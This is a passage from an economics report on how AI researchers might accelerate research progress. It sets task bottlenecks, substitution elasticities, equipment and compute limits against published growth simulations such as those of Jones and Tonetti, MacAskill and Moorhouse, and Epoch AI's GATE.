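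The true starting point could be far from 1%. The low and high estimates in the worked example differ by a factor of about 4,000. AI research effort would grow by that factor in 2.6 years at 25-fold growth a year, 5.2 years at 5-fold and 12 years at 2-fold. An error that large in the present headcount would therefore shift the date of parity by only a few years if growth is fast, but by a decade or more if it is slow.

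## Do experiments, equipment and remaining human tasks limit what AI researchers can add?

If AI can do only part of research, the remaining work caps progress, however many AI researchers there are. The headcounts so far leave out this limit because they add AI researchers to human ones as if both could do every task. The limit depends on how much of the work AI can do and on how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another.

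### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, replaces the sum of human and AI researchers with a model of tasks. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones.) People do some of the tasks in a field and machines do the others. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. Research effort is then an average of what people and machines achieve at each task:

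S = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a single task, and θ determines the kind of average. If θ is 1, the average is the ordinary one, and very high output on one task can make up for low output on another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more. The elasticity of substitution σ equals 1/(1 − θ), so σ is 0.5 when θ is −1. Jones sets λ to 1, which assumes no duplication.

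At a θ of −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer research program with a productivity of 1 at every task. Half of the tasks then become free and instant, which makes productivity at those tasks infinite. The harmonic mean rises from 1 to 2, while the ordinary average becomes infinite.

A harmonic mean works like the total time for a project whose tasks are done one after another. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and computer work takes up four of those months and a third of the budget. If the computer work became instant, the project would take eight months, or run 1.5 times as fast, and a third of the budget would be left over. If spending that money on the remaining tasks sped them up in proportion, the project would take 5.3 months and run 2.25 times as fast.

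With a θ of −1, the ceiling therefore depends only on how much of today's spending goes on tasks that AI does not improve:

highest possible gain = 1 / (share of spending on those tasks)²

### How much unlimited machine ability would add

About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labor. If machines became infinitely productive at everything the other third pays for, the rate of progress would rise 2.25-fold, as in the example. But that third also covers buildings, materials and particle accelerators, which intelligence cannot replace. If AI could do half of the non-labor tasks, five sixths of spending would be unaffected and the rate of progress would rise 1.44-fold.

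These gains are small compared with the decline in research productivity. Research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years, so a 2.25-fold gain would make up for about 15 years of decline and a 1.44-fold gain for about seven.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table below assumes that AI is infinitely good at every task it does. The middle column, following Jones, assumes that all non-labor tasks become unlimited too. The last column applies the same formula but leaves half of those non-labor tasks unchanged.

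| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Highest gain, all non-labor tasks unlimited | Highest gain, half of them unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25-fold | 1.44-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 75% | 36-fold | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 18-fold |
| 100% | no limit | 36-fold |

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what the industrial revolution did for economic growth. This requires automating about half of human research tasks, or 78% if half of the non-labor tasks stay as they are. Below the required share, even millions of AI geniuses in a data center would not speed up progress tenfold.

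Above the threshold, the required AI productivity falls quickly as more tasks are automated. To speed up progress tenfold, machines must become about 100 times as productive if 60% of human tasks are automated, but only about ten times as productive if 80% are.

Cost also matters. Jones holds the research budget fixed, so giving a task to AI helps only if the AI costs less than a person for the same output. At the token prices given earlier, AI labor costs between a hundredth and a fifth as much as a software engineer's, so the saving is large wherever AI can do the work.

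All these multiples describe the initial effect on the rate of progress, which fades as it would after any one-off increase in research effort. If β is 3.1, a single 2.25-fold gain eventually leaves technology about 30% more advanced than it would have been. Jones notes that much smaller accelerations would still matter, since raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would bring living standards to about 50 times their starting level after 150 years. But growth would stay at 2.6% only if research effort kept rising faster than it does now.

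### The effect on the number of AI researchers needed

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a formula that connects this kind of model to headcounts. Suppose AI can do a share p of the tasks that people do now, and people concentrate on the rest. With σ at 0.5, total research effort S is given by

1/S = p² / AI researchers + (1 − p)² / human researchers

This applies once AI's share of all research labor exceeds p. Until then, people still do some of the tasks that AI could do, and total research labor is the sum of human and AI labor. If AI can do at least half of the tasks, this sum therefore holds until AI labor equals human labor.

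Past that point, extra AI researchers add less and less. With a fixed number of people, total effort cannot exceed 1/(1 − p)² times the human workforce. The table applies this limit to the earlier targets, still with a λ of 0.75. The human workforce grows by 1% a year in the first two rows and stays at ten million people in the others.

| Target | AI researchers if AI can do every task | Share of tasks AI must exceed | AI researchers needed slightly above that share |
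|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 1.25% growth, after 10 years | 3.8 million | 14% | 10 million at 15% |
| Hold 1.25% growth, after 30 years | 19 million | 36% | 39 million at 40% |
| Jump to 2% growth | 8.7 million | 27% | 20 million at 30% |
| Century in a decade, first day | 205 million | 78% | 1 billion at 80% |
| Century in a decade, last day | 10.9 billion | 97% | 18.5 billion at 98% |

Each target requires AI to be able to do some minimum share of research tasks, and below that share no number of AI researchers is enough. Well above it, the earlier headcounts are nearly right. If AI can do 90% of tasks, for example, the first day of the fast decade takes 222 million AI researchers instead of 205 million. Maintaining today's rate of progress requires only modest automation, but fitting a century of progress into a decade requires AI to do almost all research tasks by the end.

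A higher σ lowers these thresholds somewhat. At σ = 0.61, AI needs to do 70% of tasks on the first day of the fast decade, instead of 78%. Including experiments and equipment would raise the thresholds, because the table covers only work that people do.

### Evidence on how strongly tasks depend on each other

The main evidence for a θ of −1 comes from research teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) used citations to score the impact of individual scientists and inventors, and compared these scores with the impact of the teams those people worked in. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, so the less-cited members predicted it better than the most-cited members did. Jones reports that θ was negative in all of the hundreds of fields they analyzed, and about −1 in the median field.

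This study compares people with people. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but a weak coauthor and a shortage of laboratory time may hold a project back to very different degrees. A citation index also doesn't show which tasks a person did. Scientists mostly work with others of similar impact, so the mixed teams that are most informative about θ may be unusual in other ways.

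Jones also argues from past inventions. Over five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity roughly tripled. Statistical software takes seconds to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. In his talk, Jones said economics doesn't seem to have sped up to match, though he conceded its progress is hard to measure.

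The lack of a visible jump is weak evidence about σ, because calculation may have been only a small part of the work. If calculation once took 5% of an economist's effort, eliminating that effort would speed up economics by 11% at a σ of 0.5 and by 29% at a σ of 0.8, and nobody could tell those two speedups apart in the history of economics.

Some tasks depend on each other. One missing part can keep a rocket from flying, and one error can ruin a long proof. An AI system that gets 98% of the steps right would do very well on an exam, where each mistake only lowers the average, but it could still fail at most long projects. People would then have to check its work, which may become a bottleneck.

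Automation can also create human work. In a published comment on Jones's paper, Hall (2025) gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new human tasks. By Jones's formula, automating half of human tasks allows at most a ninefold gain. If new human work then replaced half of what AI had taken over, the limit would fall to fourfold.

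### Laboratory equipment as a second input

Most estimates of β leave out research equipment or treat it as interchangeable with researchers. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) treats it as a separate input. The paper builds a series for the US stock of research capital from 1968 to 2019 and uses patent applications to measure the output of ideas. It estimates a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between capital and researchers, so plentiful researchers only partly make up for scarce equipment.

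Their research capital grew by 3.4% a year, compared with 2.1% for the number of researchers. They also estimate that each researcher became about 1% more productive every year, while the productivity of capital fluctuated without a lasting trend. After accounting for both inputs, they find that the remaining productivity of research fluctuates around a constant level instead of falling. In their account, researchers need ever better equipment to find new ideas, and the supply has not kept up.

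Counting capital as a research input doesn't by itself remove the decline in productivity. Capital grew faster than the number of researchers, so including it makes total input grow faster. If capital has a third of the weight, input grew by about 2.5% a year. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, so output per unit of input rose. But new applications as a percentage of existing patents, which is closer to Bloom and colleagues' definition of progress, grew by only 0.8% a year. By that measure, productivity fell by 1.7% a year, compared with 1.3% when only researchers count as input.

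In the main estimate, the choice of patents explains much of the difference from Bloom and colleagues' results. However, Growiec and colleagues report largely similar results when they use a version of TFP or only breakthrough patents.

For AI, the estimate of σ matters more than the dispute over the decline. Suppose laboratories keep the equipment they have, and capital accounts for a third of research costs. An unlimited supply of researchers could then raise research effort at most threefold if σ is 0.5, 13-fold if it is 0.7, and 81-fold if it is 0.8. Making a century of progress in a decade would require 21.5 times today's effort on the first day, which is above the limit for a σ of 0.7 unless laboratories add equipment.

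By the last day, when the required effort is about 1,090 times today's, the stock of equipment would have to be at least 13 times as large if σ is 0.8 and at least 84 times as large if σ is 0.7. To get there, it would have to grow by 30% to 56% a year, roughly nine to sixteen times as fast as research capital grew between 1968 and 2019.

### Computing power in AI companies

AI research needs few laboratories, but its experiments use a lot of computing power. Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up their own development even if the number of chips stays fixed. That is much harder if more thinking is a poor substitute for more experiments.

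In earlier work, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*) assumed that computing power and scientists substitute fairly well for each other, setting the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them at 1 in their growth model. At that value, adding more of one input alone brings smaller and smaller gains, but there is no absolute ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, so extra AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

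Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grew, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

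Neither result is secure, because the data consist of 27 yearly observations and many of the wages are imputed. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second estimate therefore contains no independent information about how companies balanced researchers against experiments.

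Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 between research tasks, but it takes that value from an Epoch AI economic model instead of estimating it. It also leaves out computing power for experiments.

The paper does offer evidence that the remaining human tasks may shrink quickly. Since 2023, the length of the software and research tasks that AI systems can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days. The paper uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, two doublings would leave 16% of it. The estimate comes from 96 tasks and depends on the assumption that length alone determines whether AI can do a task, which is less plausible for physical experiments such as surgery on mice than for programming.

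The table compares the estimates. The last column gives the highest possible gain if half of a field's budget goes to work that AI can't improve and if the field can move its money freely.

| Source | What substitutes for what | σ | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Ahmadpoor | Members of a research team | about 0.5 | 4-fold |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Research tasks | 0.61 (0 to 0.83), from other models | 6-fold (2 to 59) |
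| Growiec and colleagues | Research capital and researchers | 0.7 to 0.8 | 10- to 32-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Computing power and scientists | 1, assumed | no limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, total computing | Computing power and staff | 2.58 | no limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | Experiments and staff | about 0 | 2-fold |

The estimates concern different inputs, so averaging them would make little sense. For science outside AI companies, the evidence suggests that σ is below 1, which would put a ceiling on what AI researchers can add. The height of that ceiling is very uncertain because it rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

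### Ways around the bottlenecks

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow AI-driven research. They still think AI will more likely than not bring a century of progress in a decade, and they give several reasons why these bottlenecks might not prevent it.

Overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine it. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for it. Researchers in fields that depend on experiments could also advance theory and reanalyze old data.

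The overall gain depends on how the fields are averaged. If a fifth of all fields speed up 50-fold and the rest don't change, the ordinary average rises almost 11-fold, but the harmonic mean rises only 24%. Jones expects the economy to behave more like the harmonic mean, because people need food, housing and health care as well as software, and they spend a smaller share of their money on a product as it gets cheaper. He calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate this effect for the economy as a whole.

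An ordinary average is reasonable for counting discoveries but less so for TFP. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation uses values of λ and β estimated from TFP, so their reply fits it poorly.

Their argument about the choice of experiments is stronger. If experiments are scarce and reasoning is abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments and analyzing the results. Jones's model holds the productivity of the remaining human tasks fixed, but if better planning made each of them ten times as productive, the ceiling would be ten times as high. Whitfill and Wu describe a similar possibility in AI research. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

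It is unclear how much planning can achieve. Researchers already try to choose good experiments, and some results are valuable because nobody could have predicted them. A clever design also can't shorten an experiment that has to run for five years.

Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse list synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences as possible areas. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures and in some ways did the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of work. Jones uses AlphaFold as an example of how experiments can still limit progress, because a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug and many of the later steps are experimental. Both views can be right, because AlphaFold removed a bottleneck in structural biology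 but not the next one in drug development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to pay for more of the experiments that remain. At first, people directed by AI scientists would run many experiments in parallel, and robots would take over later. They admit that today's general-purpose robots have about the dexterity of "an extremely drunk person", but they expect that better AI will improve the robots' control and that mass production will lower their cost. Solar panels, for example, became more than 200 times cheaper per watt after 1976 as production grew.

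Robots are in principle the most complete solution, because they would let AI do physical work. They would also take the longest to arrive, because someone has to build them and the laboratories they work in. To support a century of progress in a decade, the amount of equipment would have to grow by at least 30% a year, starting at the beginning of the decade, when people would still be doing most of the building.

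MacAskill and Moorhouse make a tenfold allowance for these obstacles, which is appropriate if a bottleneck makes each AI researcher less useful by a fixed factor. But if σ is below 1 and the scarce input stays fixed, ten times as many AI researchers may bring almost no further progress. Their conclusion therefore depends much more on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks and how quickly equipment grows than on the number of AI researchers.

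### Mathematics and drug development

Pure mathematics is close to the ideal case for AI because nearly all of the work is reasoning. Suppose AI can't do 5% of the work, such as deciding which questions matter. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labor could speed up the field by a factor of up to 400. The earlier headcounts would be a fair guide for any target speedup well below that.

In drug development, researchers first identify a target in the body and find a compound that affects it, then test the compound in cells, animals and people. If 70% of the spending goes to tests that AI can't replace, the limit on the gain from AI researchers is about twofold.

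Even that assumes money saved on reasoning speeds up testing. Extra money can pay for more trials at once, but measuring five-year survival still takes five years. If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of them are trials, development would still take seven years even if instant reasoning eliminated the other three. That is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Running more trials at once would still increase the number of drugs approved each year, after a delay. Choosing better compounds would also help, since fewer trials would go to drugs that fail. AI labor combined with a larger trial budget may therefore be able to double yearly approvals, but it could not make developing each drug ten times as fast unless regulators and doctors came to accept faster kinds of evidence.

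## What growth paths do published simulations produce?

Results from published simulations range from American incomes growing by 2.5% a year in 2075 to technology improving without limit within six years. The two best-documented simulations use nearly the same values for how quickly research gets harder, but differ in how fast AI takes over work and how much the work it hasn't taken over limits the rest.

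### A decade of fivefold growth in research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse simulate a decade after parity in which AI researchers can fully replace human ones and total research effort grows fivefold every year. With their usual λ of 0.75 and β of 2.4, TFP rises about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of ordinary progress. (As explained earlier, exact integration gives about 33-fold and 280 years.)

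The acceleration takes a few years to build up. Exact integration gives TFP growth of 2.3% in the first year, 7% in the second, 19% in the third and 37% in the fourth. Growth then approaches 65% a year, the steady rate for effort that grows fivefold. The first five and a half years or so produce as much progress as a century at the ordinary rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the fivefold growth in advance. Better technology doesn't produce more AI researchers in this simulation, and a shortage of money or equipment doesn't slow them down. In footnotes, they examine two variants with stronger limits.

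In the first variant, thinking has a 70% weight in research effort, physical labor and equipment have the other 30%, and σ is 1. If the physical inputs stay fixed, AI effort has to grow 43% faster to sustain the same rate of progress. Fivefold growth would then raise TFP about 8-fold in a decade, or about 170 years of ordinary progress.

The second variant, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Philip Trammell, has much weaker returns to extra researchers. Each doubling of effort adds about 0.8 percentage points to TFP growth, so a ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. If the increase is spread evenly over the decade, it produces about 70 years of progress at the old rate, even with β set to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

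### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

The growth path in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is much slower. Jones is Charles Jones, who generalized Romer's equation in 1995. The model has no separate count of AI researchers. It represents AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people, both in making goods and in finding ideas.

Firms use either machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. The tasks depend strongly on each other (σ = 0.3). A fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more and more tasks. As output rises, research spending rises with it and produces more ideas.

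Jones and Tonetti model the production of ideas with λ at 1 and φ at −2, which corresponds to a β of 3. Research effort in their model is the output spent on research, so it grows only as fast as the economy, initially about 3% a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simulation, research effort grows by 400% a year.

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on American history. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, about 1.7% a year. They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at a given task.

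#### Continuing past patterns

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2.0%.

The value of σ explains much of this slowness. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

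(1 / share of spending on the other tasks)^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth at a σ of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75.

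These figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise by nearly 80% at a σ of 0.3. Many office workers could not quickly become electricians or nurses, so the short-run gain probably lies between the estimates with idle workers and those with full reallocation.

Historical data provide some support for the idea that the remaining tasks matter most. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of the TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. The share falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, so automating new tasks still accounts for most of the growth.

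#### Making every industry improve like computers

In the second simulation, machines across the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

Income becomes infinite in the simulation's mathematics, but energy and raw materials would run out first. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual American rate.

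Both simulations model the production of ideas the same way, but a 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4% more productive in the slow case and about 10% in the fast one. In newer runs from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026), the slow path hardly changes, while growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2050. If AI progress is rapid, with capable household robots and autonomous factories by 2030, the median forecast rises to 3.5%. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be with 2.5% growth, a bigger gain than in Jones and Tonetti's slow case but far smaller than in the fast case.

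#### Why the paths look alike for decades

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three different assumptions about the long run. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, machines never take over the last 3% of tasks. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

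The paths are the same at first because people still do about 19% of tasks. Whether machines can do the last 3% makes no difference until they have taken over the other 16%. That would take about 109 years if the human share kept shrinking by 1.7% a year, but automation speeds up, so the paths separate somewhat sooner.

Until then, the same formula approximately describes growth on all three paths:

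growth of income per person = yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)

With people improving by 0.5% a year, this gives 0.5% + 1.7% / 0.7, or about 2.9%. A small decline in other sources of productivity lowers the simulated figure to 2.0%. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which relieves the bottleneck only gradually.

With full automation, machines can produce more machines without help from people, and growth accelerates without limit. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Because these paths take decades to diverge, data from the next few decades could fit both.

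#### How close the slow case is to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between output and ideas with a number called Φ. Suppose that output rises by 1%. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas. Those ideas improve machines and people, and firms invest in more machines. Φ is the percentage by which output rises as a result:

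Φ = (λ / β) × (θ for people + θ for machines × capital share / labor share)

Here θ is the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more ideas. It is 0.5 for people, and for machines it is 4.13 in the slow case and 9.96 in the fast one. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, so Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one.

If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before, and growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, each round is stronger and growth accelerates without limit. Even then, an explosion can take a long time. A rough formula for the number of years is

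1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

For the fast case, this gives 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40, because some human tasks remain and slow it down.

The slow case is very close to the threshold. A capital share of 38% instead of 36% would push Φ slightly above 1, and Jones and Tonetti's own figure for 2023 is 42%. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti found Φ above 1 and incomes 19% above trend in 2060. In the March version, they found Φ below 1 and incomes 13% above trend. The revision replaced an eventual explosion with steady growth of 19% a year in the very long run, but hardly changed the results for the next few decades.

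### Objections to the automation dates and to σ

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. In the January version, they called this the "weak link" in their results. The simulations depend on how much faster machines improve than people. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on that difference drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

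Even an accurate history of automation may be a poor guide to AI. Earlier machines each did a narrow set of tasks, so engineers had to automate one task after another. A general-purpose system could take over many tasks at about the same time. In the growth formula above, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 10% a year would raise its contribution to growth from 2.4 to roughly 14 percentage points.

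Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Language models alone can't do these tasks, so the dispute is largely about robots. If capable general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, even the fast case may be too slow. Charles Jones supports a gradual transition by pointing out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for them.

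A σ of 0.3 is low compared with the estimates for research discussed earlier, which are mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labor, whereas σ measures substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms buy more machines partly because they automate more tasks, so the measured elasticity between capital and labor can be higher than σ. This is a reason to set σ below that estimate.

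If ChatGPT's automation rates are right, past growth limits how high σ can be. At a σ of 0.5, all sources of productivity other than machines would have had to decline by at least 0.9% a year since 1950, which is hard to believe. But past growth alone can't determine σ, because automation at half ChatGPT's rates with a σ of 0.65 would have contributed as much to growth as automation at ChatGPT's rates with a σ of 0.3. If AI then sped up automation by a given amount, incomes would gain twice as much with a σ of 0.65 as with a σ of 0.3.

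*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises several other objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines, whereas companies would direct research towards the tasks that hold them back most. It also cannot represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish AI research from other research. And it keeps λ and φ constant, although AI might raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier results.

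Raising φ from −2 to −1 would lift Φ in the slow case from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode. By the rough formula, that would still take more than a century.

Adding digital workers to the model, as the critique proposes, could change its results for the next few decades much more. In the current model, tasks that people still do depend on a human workforce that grows by 1% a year. The number of digital workers could grow as fast as companies bought computing power, which would directly relieve the labor shortage. Machines might also make people better at the tasks they keep. Under the growth formula, if human productivity improved by an extra percentage point a year, growth would rise by one point.

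### AI as equipment for scientists

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson treat AI as equipment that helps scientists. They estimate idea production functions for two computer vision tasks and find that AI research relies considerably more on capital than traditional research. If other fields adopt deep learning, their research should also rely more on capital, mainly computing power.

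Capital can grow much faster than the number of scientists. Suppose computing power grows by 10% a year and the number of scientists by 1%, with σ at 1. If capital has a weight of 30% in research effort, total effort grows by 3.7% a year. If its weight rises to 70%, effort grows by 7.3% a year, which in the long run would almost double the rate of progress.

*Impact of R&D and AI Investments on Economic Growth and Credit Rating* (2024) reports that wide adoption of deep learning in American research would double the rate of productivity growth.

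That is a large gain from a modest use of AI, since people still do research in every field. It also depends on two strong assumptions: that other sciences can use computing power as productively as computer vision does, and that σ is 1, which puts no ceiling on the gain.

### Growth without AI scientists

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which AI automates ordinary work. Investment in chips and algorithms provides more computing power, which trains more capable models and runs more digital workers. Part of what those workers produce pays for more computing power. Annual economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

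Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. The economy in Jones and Tonetti's model grows by 2% a year with machines already doing 81% of tasks, so the share of tasks alone can't explain the difference in growth. *GATE* counts the tasks that people do now, and its digital workforce can grow very fast.

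It also has a higher σ, about 0.61 by default, which is a midpoint between estimates for whole economies that range from 0.45 to 0.87. If machines became infinitely productive at work that accounts for 30% of spending, output would rise by about 17% with Jones and Tonetti's σ and by 73% with this one.

The default simulation is not a credible forecast. It puts growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". It also puts ideal AI investment at $25 trillion for 2025, while actual capital spending on AI is still just under $1 trillion a year. One reason is that the simulation assumes a single planner who knows exactly how AI will develop and makes all the investment decisions.

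Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles. AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their jobs can't move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and exceeds 30% around full automation.

This model lets software replace people at any task, even those that would need a robot, which makes growth too fast. But it also leaves out AI's effect on other sciences, which may make growth too slow. Epoch AI left this effect out partly because, with many parameter values, consumption would become infinite and the planner's problem would be hard to solve.

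*GATE* cannot show how many AI researchers would be needed to offset declining research productivity. It does show that output could grow quickly without any improvement in general science, so a high GDP forecast is not evidence of equally fast scientific progress.

A simulation by RAND, an American research organization, produces a smaller effect. It compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI can replace them. Annual GDP growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average with autonomous AI, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND presents this as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that companies can deploy autonomous AI safely.

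### When automated research accelerates without limit

The condition for unlimited acceleration is easiest to see in AI software. Suppose that AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed. Research effort S then rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The idea production function becomes

growth of A = α × A^(λ − β)

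Growth accelerates as software improves if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is less than 1, growth slows because research gets harder faster than the AI workforce expands.

λ/β can be estimated from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. TFP has clearly grown more slowly than research effort, with a λ/β of only about 0.31. *GATE* draws on earlier estimates of about 1.25 for software and 5.2 for the computing power a dollar buys. The feedback therefore looks much stronger in AI's own technology than in the economy as a whole.

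Several fields can also support each other. Better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve software as well as the next chips. If people and AI combine with a σ of 1 and the human workforce is constant, a simplified condition for two fields is

(automated share × λ/β) for software + (automated share × λ/β) for chips > 1

Suppose λ/β is only 0.8 for software. Fully automated software research would then slow down on its own. If AI also did 5% of chip research, it would add 0.05 × 5.2, or 0.26. The total would be 1.06, just enough for unlimited acceleration.

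*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) studies this kind of feedback in a network of research fields and adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other fields lead to infinite growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

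The economic loop can be powerful even though λ/β is low for TFP. If research spending is a fixed share of output, σ is 1, and firms invest more as output rises, then with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, growth accelerates without limit once machines earn more than about 69% of all income. Above that share, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by more than 3.2%, which funds enough extra research to outweigh the added difficulty of finding further improvements.

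Automating production can matter more for growth than automating research. In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

Whether the condition is met is a poor guide to timing. Growth takes about 40 years to explode in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, but six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. A strong feedback loop in AI software would provide many AI researchers, but other sciences might not be able to use them.

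### Which assumption produces most of the spread?

The table compares the main simulations. A dash means a simulation has no single comparable value. For *GATE*, λ applies to research spending, and a percentage increase in spending has less effect than an equal percentage increase in researchers.

| Simulation | How AI enters | λ and β | σ | What drives automation | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
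| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Replaces human researchers | 0.75 and 2.4 | Perfect substitutes | Research effort grows 5-fold a year, set in advance | TFP rises 33- to 50-fold in a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | Automates tasks in production and research | 1 and 3 | 0.3 | Machines improve at their historical pace | Growth of 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Automates tasks in production and research | 1 and 3 | 0.3 | All machines improve as fast as computers | Growth near 10% by 2040 |
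| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | Equips scientists with computing power | – | 1 | Research fields adopt deep learning | Productivity growth doubles |
| *GATE* | Does ordinary work, but not general science | 0.14 and 0.08 for chips, 0.14 and 0.32 for software | 0.61 | Investment in computing power | Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
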